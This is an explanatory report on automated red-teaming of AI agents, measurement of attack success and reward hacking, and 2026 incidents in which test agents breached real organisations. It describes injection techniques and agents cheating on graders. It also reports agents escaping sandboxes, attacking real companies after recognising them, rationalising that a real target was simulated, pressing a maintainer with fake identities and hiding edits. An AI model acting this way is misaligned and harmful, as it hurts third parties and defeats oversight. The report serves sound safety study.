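An attacker can succeed often by repeating one trick. To measure this, Damianakis and Psounis used a list of 34 techniques, classified by how the planted text is constructed. Some fake the source of the text, and others switch languages or present the request as fiction. Their attacker, AutoPI, tries 132 variants of these techniques, then reworks those that fail.

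With equal computing budgets, this sweep succeeded in 42.9 percent of AgentDojo scenarios, and the strongest trained attacker succeeded in 84.1 percent. But the sweep succeeded with 31 techniques, and the trained attacker with only 21. More than 99 percent of the trained attacker's successes included some claim of authority. When AutoPI instead focused on improving one strong stock attack, its success rate rose to 68.2 percent, but its coverage fell to 20 techniques. Testers therefore have to choose between breaking the target as often as possible and finding as many different weaknesses as possible, which is usually more useful for repairs.

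The comparison favors AutoPI somewhat, because its coverage was measured with the same list that guided its search. On measures of variety that ignore the list, it led clearly only in scenarios that the stock attack could not break. All the attackers had trouble against a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5. AutoPI succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios, two trained attackers in 5 each, and the stock attack in 4, but these differences are too small to rank the attackers reliably.

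### One agent attacks and another defends

OpenAI also found in early experiments that an attacker trained against a single defending model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. It therefore trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, and a defender earned one when it resisted the attack and finished its own task. Once a defender could resist one kind of attack, the attacker had to find another.

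Early in this training, the attacker wrote commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later, it began planting text that imitates the target's private reasoning, and the target continues that text as if it were its own. OpenAI reports in its announcement of *GPT-Red* that such attacks succeeded at rates reaching 95 percent or more against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

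Computer-security researchers call this contest a red-against-blue simulation, after the two sides in war games. The blue side can be a model that isn't being trained, as in *RvB* (2026). There, a red agent looks for a way into software and reports how to reproduce the attack. A blue agent uses the report to find the faulty files, writes a patch and checks that the software still works. If the first patch fails, the blue agent gets up to three more tries.

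Other simulations cover a whole company network. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) sets a red agent against AI defenders in a network of many machines. A language model revises the red agent's strategy every 20 steps, and a smaller program, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses each action. The red agent must explore the network, break in, gain wider permissions and do damage, while seeing only part of the network at any time.

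Such contests let both sides improve without risk to a working network. But according to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), they rely on simplified models of the world, and the results often fail to carry over to real operations. Tighter restrictions on the red agent make a simulation safer but less realistic. One side may also learn only how to beat its usual opponent. At OpenAI, attackers that trained against a defender that was not learning did well against that defender and worse against others.

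### An assessment in three hours

Automated attackers still leave a lot of work to people, who choose the methods, connect the software and sort the results. The security company Dreadnode has built an agent to do this work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a test in which an operator typed the objectives in ordinary language and wrote no code. The agent chose three published attack methods and five ways of presenting the request, including translation, role-play and leaving it unchanged.

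The target was Meta's Llama Scout, a mid-size open-weight model from April 2025. In about three hours, the agent carried out 674 attacks in pursuit of 68 harmful goals, using 7,727 tries. Dreadnode reports a success rate of 85 percent.

That figure matches the number of "findings", 573, divided by the number of attacks. In the same results, only 401 attacks, or 59.5 percent, count as full successes, with 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. At least 152 of the findings must therefore come from refused attacks, and 152 is also the number of findings rated low in severity. The lower figure is the better measure of how often the target did what the attacker wanted.

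Llama Scout was also an easy target, since undisguised requests succeeded 80 percent of the time. The test scored only the model's written answers, such as a phishing email or a ransomware program, so it doesn't show how well the system would attack an agent through its tools. Dreadnode designed the system to do that too.

The paper acknowledges that a full assessment would take days, that the judging model can make mistakes, and that no catalog of attacks is complete. Dreadnode did not compare the agent's choices with those of expert testers, so the claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours is based on the company's own experience. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, co-author Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda said that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, deception tailored to a situation, and new kinds of attack.

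Some AI attackers refuse to run legitimate tests. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent's underlying model sometimes mistook a test for a harmful request and declined to plan it. Dreadnode avoided this by using Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge. In some of its experiments, OpenAI used an internal "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. Outside testers rarely have access to such models. Refusals are most likely on subjects such as self-harm and biological weapons, so automated tests may have the largest gaps where the possible harm is greatest.

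### Simulated tools and workplaces

In most tests, the target's tools are imitations. OpenAI built many of GPT-Red's test environments from tasks it already used for ordinary training. The software pauses the target at a suitable moment and lets the attacker change one thing an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email, a calendar entry, part of a web page or a file in a code project. Some attacks are images, including a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a harmful web address printed on it.

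Simulated environments make tests repeatable. The software can restore the same mailbox and bank balance before each run, so testers can try the same attack on two models or check a fix under identical conditions. Testers can also attempt things that nobody would allow on a live system, such as deleting a firm's files.

An attack that works in a simulation can also work on the real system if the simulation is close enough. OpenAI tested this on a vending machine in its office, built by Andon Labs and run by an AI agent that sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. The AI attacker, GPT-Red, practiced on a simulation that closely matched the real system and then attacked the machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell at the same price, and canceled another customer's order. The test covered only one system, and GPT-Red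 had both a simulation and a description of it, which an outside criminal might lack.

### Simulated users and co-workers

A target often has to talk to someone during a test. One method in *PI-Hunter* (2026) uses a language model to play the user. This simulated user studies the target's tools, then steers the conversation toward sources that might contain planted instructions. Afterwards, a separate model reads the transcript and identifies the tampered sources. A model could similarly play the invoice assistant's owner or a colleague who approves payments.

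Simulated people do not behave much like real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and to 31 models playing customers. They all dealt with the same agent, which handled airline bookings and shop orders. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely its behavior and its ratings of the agent matched those of the people. The best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

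The simulated customers were too polite and too much alike. They gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they tried something else instead of objecting. This made the agent look more successful than it was with real people. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

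Both studies concern honest customers. Training an attacking model on its successes tends to reward persistence, so excessive politeness is probably a bigger problem in the other roles. If the invoice assistant hides an overdue notice and gives a weak excuse, a simulated owner may accept it, while a real one might call the supplier and discover the failure.

The simulated customers in these studies each existed for one conversation. Generative agents with memory, like the townspeople that Park and colleagues created in 2023, could stand in for people whom the target deals with over months. A simulated supplier might remember that the target had questioned a change of bank account, and send a reassuring message before the next bill. Memory makes such a character consistent but doesn't correct the underlying model's habits, so a supplier that runs on an overly agreeable model may still give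 up sooner than a real fraudster would.

### A simulated society

Some failures may appear only when several agents work together. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) tests for these with a simulated society of 100 agents in eight fields, including finance, food and science, with 32 tools among them. In each round, the software picks one or more agents at random. A model called the kaleidoscope then writes a difficult scenario that those agents can attempt with their tools, together or in competition.

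Another model, the orchestrator, decides whose turn it is and assigns each agent beliefs and emotions based on the conversation so far. The characters in the 2023 town, by contrast, acted on their own memories. When the scenario ends, or after ten interactions, several judges score each agent from −2 (catastrophically harmful) to 2 (very helpful), and the worst score counts. Another model then summarizes the agents' weaknesses for the kaleidoscope to use in later rounds.

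The researchers ran 100 rounds for each combination of target, scenario writer and method. All the target models are now old. When the model DeepSeek R1 wrote the scenarios, at least one agent behaved unsafely in 7 to 11 percent of the scenarios given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in 87 to 96 percent of those given to a Mistral model.

Seeing earlier rounds did not always help the model writing the scenarios. When DeepSeek R1 wrote scenarios to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it exposed a failure in 47 percent of them if it had no information about past rounds. The rate fell to 27 percent when it saw the past scenarios and scores, but rose to 66 percent when it was also told to imitate its successes and avoid its failures. Amazon's Nova Lite, a weaker scenario writer, became more repetitive when it could see its earlier work.

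In every setup, scenarios with several agents exposed a failure more often than scenarios with one. The paper suggests that agents may behave less safely when they interact. A simpler explanation is that the paper counts a scenario as a failure if even one agent behaves unsafely. If each agent independently had a 20 percent chance of failing, a scenario with three agents would fail about 49 percent of the time. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how often the same agent fails alone and in a group.

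## What an attack success rate shows

If eight of 400 attempts on an agent succeed, the attack success rate is 2 percent. Apart from any mistakes by the judge, that figure exactly describes those 400 attempts. But a regulator or buyer wants to know how often future attempts will succeed, and the rate is only an estimate of that.

An attack success rate estimates a probability, as Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. To define that probability, testers have to settle what counts as success, which harmful goals the test cases represent, and what the attacker knows and may do. If they change any of these choices, the rate can rise or fall even though the agent is the same.

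### The attacker's effort

Suppose that each false bill has a 2 percent chance of fooling the invoice assistant. If the attempts are independent and p is the chance of success on each, an attacker who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2 percent and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is about 87 percent. The table gives the chance for other values of p and k.

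| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against the most resistant model and 8.5 percent of the time against the least resistant. This difference matters a great deal if an attacker tries ten times, but hardly at all if the attacker tries a thousand times.

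The same test can therefore produce both a reassuring figure and an alarming one. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports a 100 percent success rate for Gray Swan's competitions and a rate of one violation in every 25 chats.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another, but the chance of success can differ greatly between tasks. If an attack always works on 2 tasks out of 100 and never on the other 98, the average success rate is 2 percent whether each task is tried once or a hundred times. In CAISI's test of an agent, 25 attempts raised the average success rate only from 57 to 80 percent. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been nearly 100 percent.

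Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts because they learn from each failure, or worse if the owner blocks an account after a few suspicious messages. An attack that works on one agent is more likely to work on others. Zou reports that between 15 and 50 percent of attacks also work on other models, so a firm that runs five different agents does not have five independent defenses.

### What a clean result leaves open

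If testers send the assistant n false bills and it catches them all, the true success rate may still be above zero. An agent that fails with probability p would pass all n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

upper bound = 3 / n

If none of n independent test attacks succeeds, the 95 percent upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without a successful attack, the bound is 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, a fraudster who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 runs without a successful attack.

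The bound covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried. The calculation treats the runs as a random sample of attacks, but testers can sample only attacks they have thought of. For example, any number of extra runs with CAISI's strongest ready-made attack would still not have revealed that a tailored one worked about seven times as often.

Repeating the same attacks also adds less evidence than the total number of runs suggests. Three hundred runs with no successful attack might consist of ten attacks, each repeated 30 times. Those runs are good evidence about the ten attacks, but they are a sample of only ten from the wider family, so the upper bound on the share of the family that works is about 26 percent. A buyer who hears of 300 clean runs should therefore ask how many different attacks they included.

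### The choice of tasks

A high rate is alarming only if the tasks are harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines an earlier study that used 160 requests, each meant to violate a rule in AI companies' usage policies. The models complied with many of the requests even when the testers had not disguised them. One adult-content request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. Of the ten requests about political activities, the Microsoft researchers judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80 percent in that category for two OpenAI models, and presented it as a failure to enforce the company's own rules.

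Tests of agents have similar problems. If half the "attacks" in a test of the invoice assistant asked it to forward a public price list, the success rate would be high, but those attacks would do little harm. If the testers included only attempts to empty the account, which the bank would block anyway, the rate would be low, but the assistant might still pay small false bills. A reader can't detect either problem from the percentage and has to see the tasks, or at least a fair sample of them.

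### When the judge is wrong

Judges make two kinds of mistake. They miss real successes, and they count failed attacks as successes. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. The observed rate is a mixture of the two:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

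Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a report gives an attack success rate of 10 percent, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The true rate is then (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9 percent. In 1,000 runs, about 59 attacks would succeed, and the judge would count 53 of them. It would also wrongly count 47 of the 941 failed attacks as successes, so nearly half of the reported successes would be false.

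The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it, which testers usually estimate by having people check a sample of verdicts. If the false-positive rate in this example were 3 percent instead of 5, the true rate would be 8 percent. With a false-positive rate of 8 percent, the true rate would be 2.4 percent. Errors in these estimates matter most for resistant agents, because almost all their runs are failed attacks that the judge could miscount as successes. A judge with a 5 percent false-positive rate can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails once in a thousand attempts.

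Equally safe systems can also look different if the judge makes different errors on each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* constructs an example in which half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and about 80 percent of the judge's verdicts on each are correct. The judge makes more false alarms on the first system and misses more successes on the second, so the observed success rate is 60 percent for the first and 46 percent for the second.

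This happens in practice. Two automatic judges often misclassified safe responses from Claude 2.1, a 2023 Anthropic model, as compliance because the model had an unusual way of responding safely. They seldom made that mistake with other models. Attack methods can cause such errors too. Some add strings of nonsense characters that confuse the target, and common judges sometimes score the confused answers as successes. The Microsoft researchers found that studies rarely report a judge's accuracy for each target. They also urge caution about the accuracy figures that exist, because no one can measure how accurately a judge identifies "harmful" answers without first defining the term.

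Judges do better when the failure is concrete. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could cheat on, for example by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the file that tested it. The study compared a language-model judge with human review and found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. Adding tests that the agent could not see improved detection only slightly. The result is weaker evidence about borderline cases, where people might also disagree.

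Human review of the flagged runs removes false alarms but does not find successes the judge missed. NIST had people confirm every instance of successful cheating in its analysis of past benchmark runs, but warned that its transcript tool might have missed some and that its figures were counts of detections, not absolute claims about any model. With no false alarms, the true rate is the observed rate divided by the sensitivity. A confirmed rate of 10 percent from a tool that catches 80 percent of cases would mean a true rate of 12.5 percent.

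A tool that relies on the agent's stated reasoning may miss many cases of cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a benchmark in which 72 percent of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. In the other 28 percent, a judge would have had to recognize the cheating from the actions alone.

### Comparing results from different studies

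*Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that AI researchers often compare attack success rates that were measured in different ways. One study reported that its method for getting past a model's refusals succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests, and an older method on 31 percent. The older method got one answer to each request, while the new one got 392, under 49 different settings, and counted as successful if the answer that a scoring model picked as most promising passed the judge. A request with a 1 percent chance of success on each try would yield at least one success in 392 independent tries about 98 percent of the time. The two reported rates therefore don't show which method is better.

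The Microsoft researchers repeated part of the experiment with two versions of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. With most settings, a single answer succeeded about 20 percent of the time. Settings that made the model's answers more random hardly changed this average, but they gave more requests a small chance of success. As a result, many more requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries. The repeated tries accounted for much of the original study's high success rates, which the study had attributed largely to the settings.

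To see how much clever attack methods add to plain repetition, they also asked Llama 2 the same undisguised questions 50 times each, at a highly random setting. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 percent of the questions. In another study, the best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88 percent on the same model, and most of the others had scored below 60. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the researchers did not treat the results as directly comparable. They recommend that anyone who claims a new attack works should first show that it beats plain repetition.

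All these experiments used chatbots that are now old, but the arithmetic is the same for agents. Two rates are comparable if the tasks, number of tries, attacker's knowledge and rule for success are the same, and the judge makes similar errors on both targets. The best comparisons usually come from a single study that tested all the systems. Even then, an attack that the testers developed against one system may make that system look worse than the others.

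### A tracker of cheating

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the public tracker launched in December 2026, also measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that passes the check on its work without doing the job properly. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Scores for 20 models ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

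These rates come from scenarios in which an agent does an ordinary job that offers an opportunity to cheat. Nobody attacks the agent, so they are not attack success rates. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

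Models rank differently on resistance to attack than on cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic models take the first seven places for cheating, and Google's Gemini 4 models score between 8.0 and 19.5 percent. But iAfrica reports that two Gemini 4 models did best against indirect prompt injection. For the owner of the invoice assistant, the injection results are more relevant to the risk of false bills, while the cheating results are more relevant to whether the assistant would skip an approval to finish sooner.

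Even the tracker's attack figures need careful reading. Injection attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3 percent of the time. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, attackers succeeded against the same model in 11.4 percent of attempts, each a single user message. Fifteen independent attempts at 11.4 percent would succeed at least once 84 percent of the time. Much of the difference between the two rates could therefore come from how attempts were counted, although the two tests also used different attacks.

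The cheating test has only 25 scenarios, so its margins of error are wide. It repeated each variant of a scenario five times, across 11 environments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, according to Faisal. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, and so would a model that cheated about 4 percent of the time in every scenario. The owner could keep the first model away from the kind of job in which it cheats, but would have to monitor the second on every job. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which help to tell these cases apart.

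The ranking supports broad distinctions, since sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1 percent, is far too small to establish which cheats less. Opus 5.5 probably cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0 percent, but the evidence for that is much weaker. The low scores also suggest that the judge rarely raises false alarms, at least on the top models, because a 5 percent false-positive rate would have pushed every score to about 5 percent or more. The judge could still have missed some cheating.

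CheatBench, another test, uses different tasks and gives different results. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released it in October 2026. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11 percent, and that the next lowest was 39 percent. Any OpenAI model it tested must therefore have scored at least 39 percent, although OpenAI models fill the tracker's first four places. Newer model versions may explain part of the difference. Both tests show a low rate for Opus 5.5 and a high one for Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating, so the wording of a task can also change the score.

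A good ranking on the tracker doesn't show that a model will avoid other kinds of misconduct. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in simulated cybersecurity evaluations, an earlier version of the tracker's top model attacked targets outside its assigned limits more often than two older OpenAI models did. The institute had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, and the tasks were much more specialized than Gray Swan's, so the results don't contradict the tracker. Researchers at Anthropic warn that in such comparisons, one model may look better than another only because testers haven't found the setup that would make it fail, and that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test.

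In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says the goal should be a rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8 percent per opportunity, an agent would have about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. But Gray Swan wrote its scenarios to contain an opportunity, and most jobs may not. An owner would have to know how often one comes up in the assistant's own work before using the score to predict how often it will cheat.

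### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues argued that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk is security theater, and their criticism is partly about evidence. In the exercises they examined, some testers with little time kept producing the same kind of harm because it was easy, and didn't test for harder ones. Developers published examples of harmful behavior in only three of the six cases, and there was no standard for what to report. The researchers also read public comments to NIST, and concluded that talk of red-teaming did more to reassure regulators than to solve a problem.

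One documented failure is strong evidence, however poor the rest of the exercise was. If the invoice assistant pays a false bill in a fair test, it doesn't matter that the testers tried only three attacks and chose them badly. The Microsoft researchers exempt this use of red-teaming from their criticism, describing it as a kind of existence proof. Someone still has to check the transcript, in case the judge was wrong or the attacker changed something that no outsider could reach, but that is much easier than checking whether a low attack success rate reflects a safe agent.

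The charge is therefore most convincing when a company presents a low rate as proof of safety. A company can lower its rate without reporting any false numbers by giving testers less time, replaying old attacks or choosing easy tasks. These shortcuts also make testers less likely to find failures, so a regulator who rewards low rates gives companies a reason to test badly.

Finding failures isn't enough either if no developer holds back a release because of them, as was the case in the six exercises. Feffer and colleagues want testers to state beforehand how much risk is acceptable, and to name afterwards who is responsible for repairs. If the owner of the invoice assistant decides before the test that a single payment to an unknown account will delay its launch, one successful attack is enough to delay it, and the owner doesn't need a success rate.

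## Tests that reached real systems

During tests in 2026, AI agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computers of organizations that were not involved in the tests. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent also tried to trick a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. All of these were tests of hacking skill, so the testers had told the agents to attack something and had removed some of the safeguards that might have stopped them.

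### Why testers remove safeguards

Capture-the-flag challenges are a common test of hacking skill. Testers hide a piece of secret information, the "flag", on a machine in a simulated network, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. As in other capability tests, the usual safeguards could hide the skill testers want to measure. OpenAI (2026) explained after its accident that it runs such tests without its usual filters to estimate a model's maximum abilities.

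Developers differ in how many safeguards they remove for testing. The Claude models in Anthropic's accidents ran without the usual filters and monitoring but kept their safety training, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's models were also less likely than usual to refuse hacking requests.

In both cases, the test environment has to prevent the harm that safeguards prevent in ordinary use. If testers accidentally connect the invoice assistant to a real bank, it may pay a false bill. An agent told to break into whatever holds the flag can do far more damage through an open connection, and it may keep trying for many hours. How safe it is to remove safeguards therefore depends on how well the test environment is isolated. After Meta's accident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to the company to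 question how it authorizes reduced safeguards in tests.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They were supposed to have no internet access, but the isolation failed because they found previously unknown flaws in software the test environment relied on.

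Once online, the agents looked for the answers to their tasks and guessed that Hugging Face might store them. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The agents also used accounts on four other services and took over someone else's application on the cloud platform Modal.

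Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models. The company had informed law enforcement and did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. Its investigators first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

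On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by agents in the ExploitGym test. On July 20, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

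OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules and saw agents leaving messages for one another. On June 27, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and allowed cybersecurity tests to resume on July 7, and agents were online again the next day. The leaders of the response had not grasped what the messages between agents meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response.

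The intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores. Most had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24, it had found six runs, in three incidents, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organizations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the victims on July 27. By the time it published its account on July 30, it had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

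Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total includes runs in which the connection may have been closed, so this rate doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack a real system when it can. But it shows how an event too rare to appear in a few hundred trials can still produce several victims when a company runs tests on this scale.

All three incidents took place in test environments built by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several AI developers. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither knew. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Since realistic tests often include convincing company names and websites, coming across a real company did not by itself prove that something had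 gone wrong.

The three models responded differently as signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs, it attacked the real company, obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. It recognized in every run that the company was real, but carried on. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
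- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public library of code for the programming language Python. It had written in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used.
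- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

The July count was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abandon its task. This brought the total to seven runs.

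Anthropic's later assessment describes a much wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other similarly severe case. The assessment also makes the Opus 4.7 incident look more serious than before. In that incident, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Representative Casar's office pointed out in a letter that the April incident went undetected for about three months. The office found nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught these cases. The January incident strengthens that criticism, since it went unnoticed for about seven months and was missed by the first search designed to find it.

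### Meta, Google and another OpenAI test

Irregular's faulty setup affected other customers too. On August 5, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters (2026) reported that Meta attributed the accident to an error by Irregular that gave the model internet access. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the hacked company's internal systems.

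OpenAI disclosed a similar accident around the same time. According to its explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), a fictional target in one of Irregular's tests had the same name as a real domain, and the model exploited the real website. Some news reports confuse this case with the Hugging Face intrusion, but ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular had no part in that intrusion.

Google took the longest to say anything publicly. During a test by Irregular in May, its Gemini model got into the systems of three companies, in one case by guessing passwords and in the others with login details it found in a public repository. Irregular told the affected AI companies about the problem in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* inquired about them, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

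Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the model treated the websites as part of the test and stopped in all three cases. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the matter because it believed its safety checks had worked as intended. The model stopped only after it had entered protected systems, so the checks limited the damage but did not prevent the break-ins.

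### The British test

AISI deliberately left the internet connection open in its test. Its *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed to download tools, and that the institute wanted to give them the same resources as a capable human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters. The agents had to solve a challenge in a simulated network, and AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models.

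In ten runs between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

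AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28. Within about an hour, they ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The institute published its account on August 4, after informing GitHub, which hosts the project. It found no evidence of harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert, and that no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

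### Who noticed, and how late

The table covers the main cases. Delays run from the earliest incident in each row, except where noted.

| Models and date | Who ran the test | Who was harmed or targeted | Who noticed | Delay before victims knew | Delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 11–13 | OpenAI | Hugging Face and users of other services | Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected it within days | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
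| Anthropic, three incidents from April | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Three organizations and others that ran the package | Anthropic, July 23–24 | About 3 months | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, January | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Third parties | Anthropic, August | About 7 months or more | About 8 months |
| Meta | Irregular | One company | Irregular told AI companies in late July | Unclear | About a week after Irregular's warning |
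| Google, May | Irregular | Three companies | Irregular told AI companies in late July | About 2 months or more | About 4 months |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, July 25–28 | AISI | A software maintainer and other GitHub users | AISI, July 28 | 10 days or less | 10 days |

Testers with live security monitoring found out within days, while the cases that depended on someone rereading old transcripts took months to discover. Much of the discovery followed from Hugging Face's disclosure, which helped OpenAI identify its own agents. OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic alerted Irregular on July 27. Irregular warned the other companies at about the same time. If the agents had chosen a victim with weaker monitoring, several of these accidents might have stayed hidden much longer.

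More cases emerged as companies kept looking. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for Medicare statistics on June 18. He complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held only aggregate data, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was still reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and testing.

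### Operational failure or flawed models

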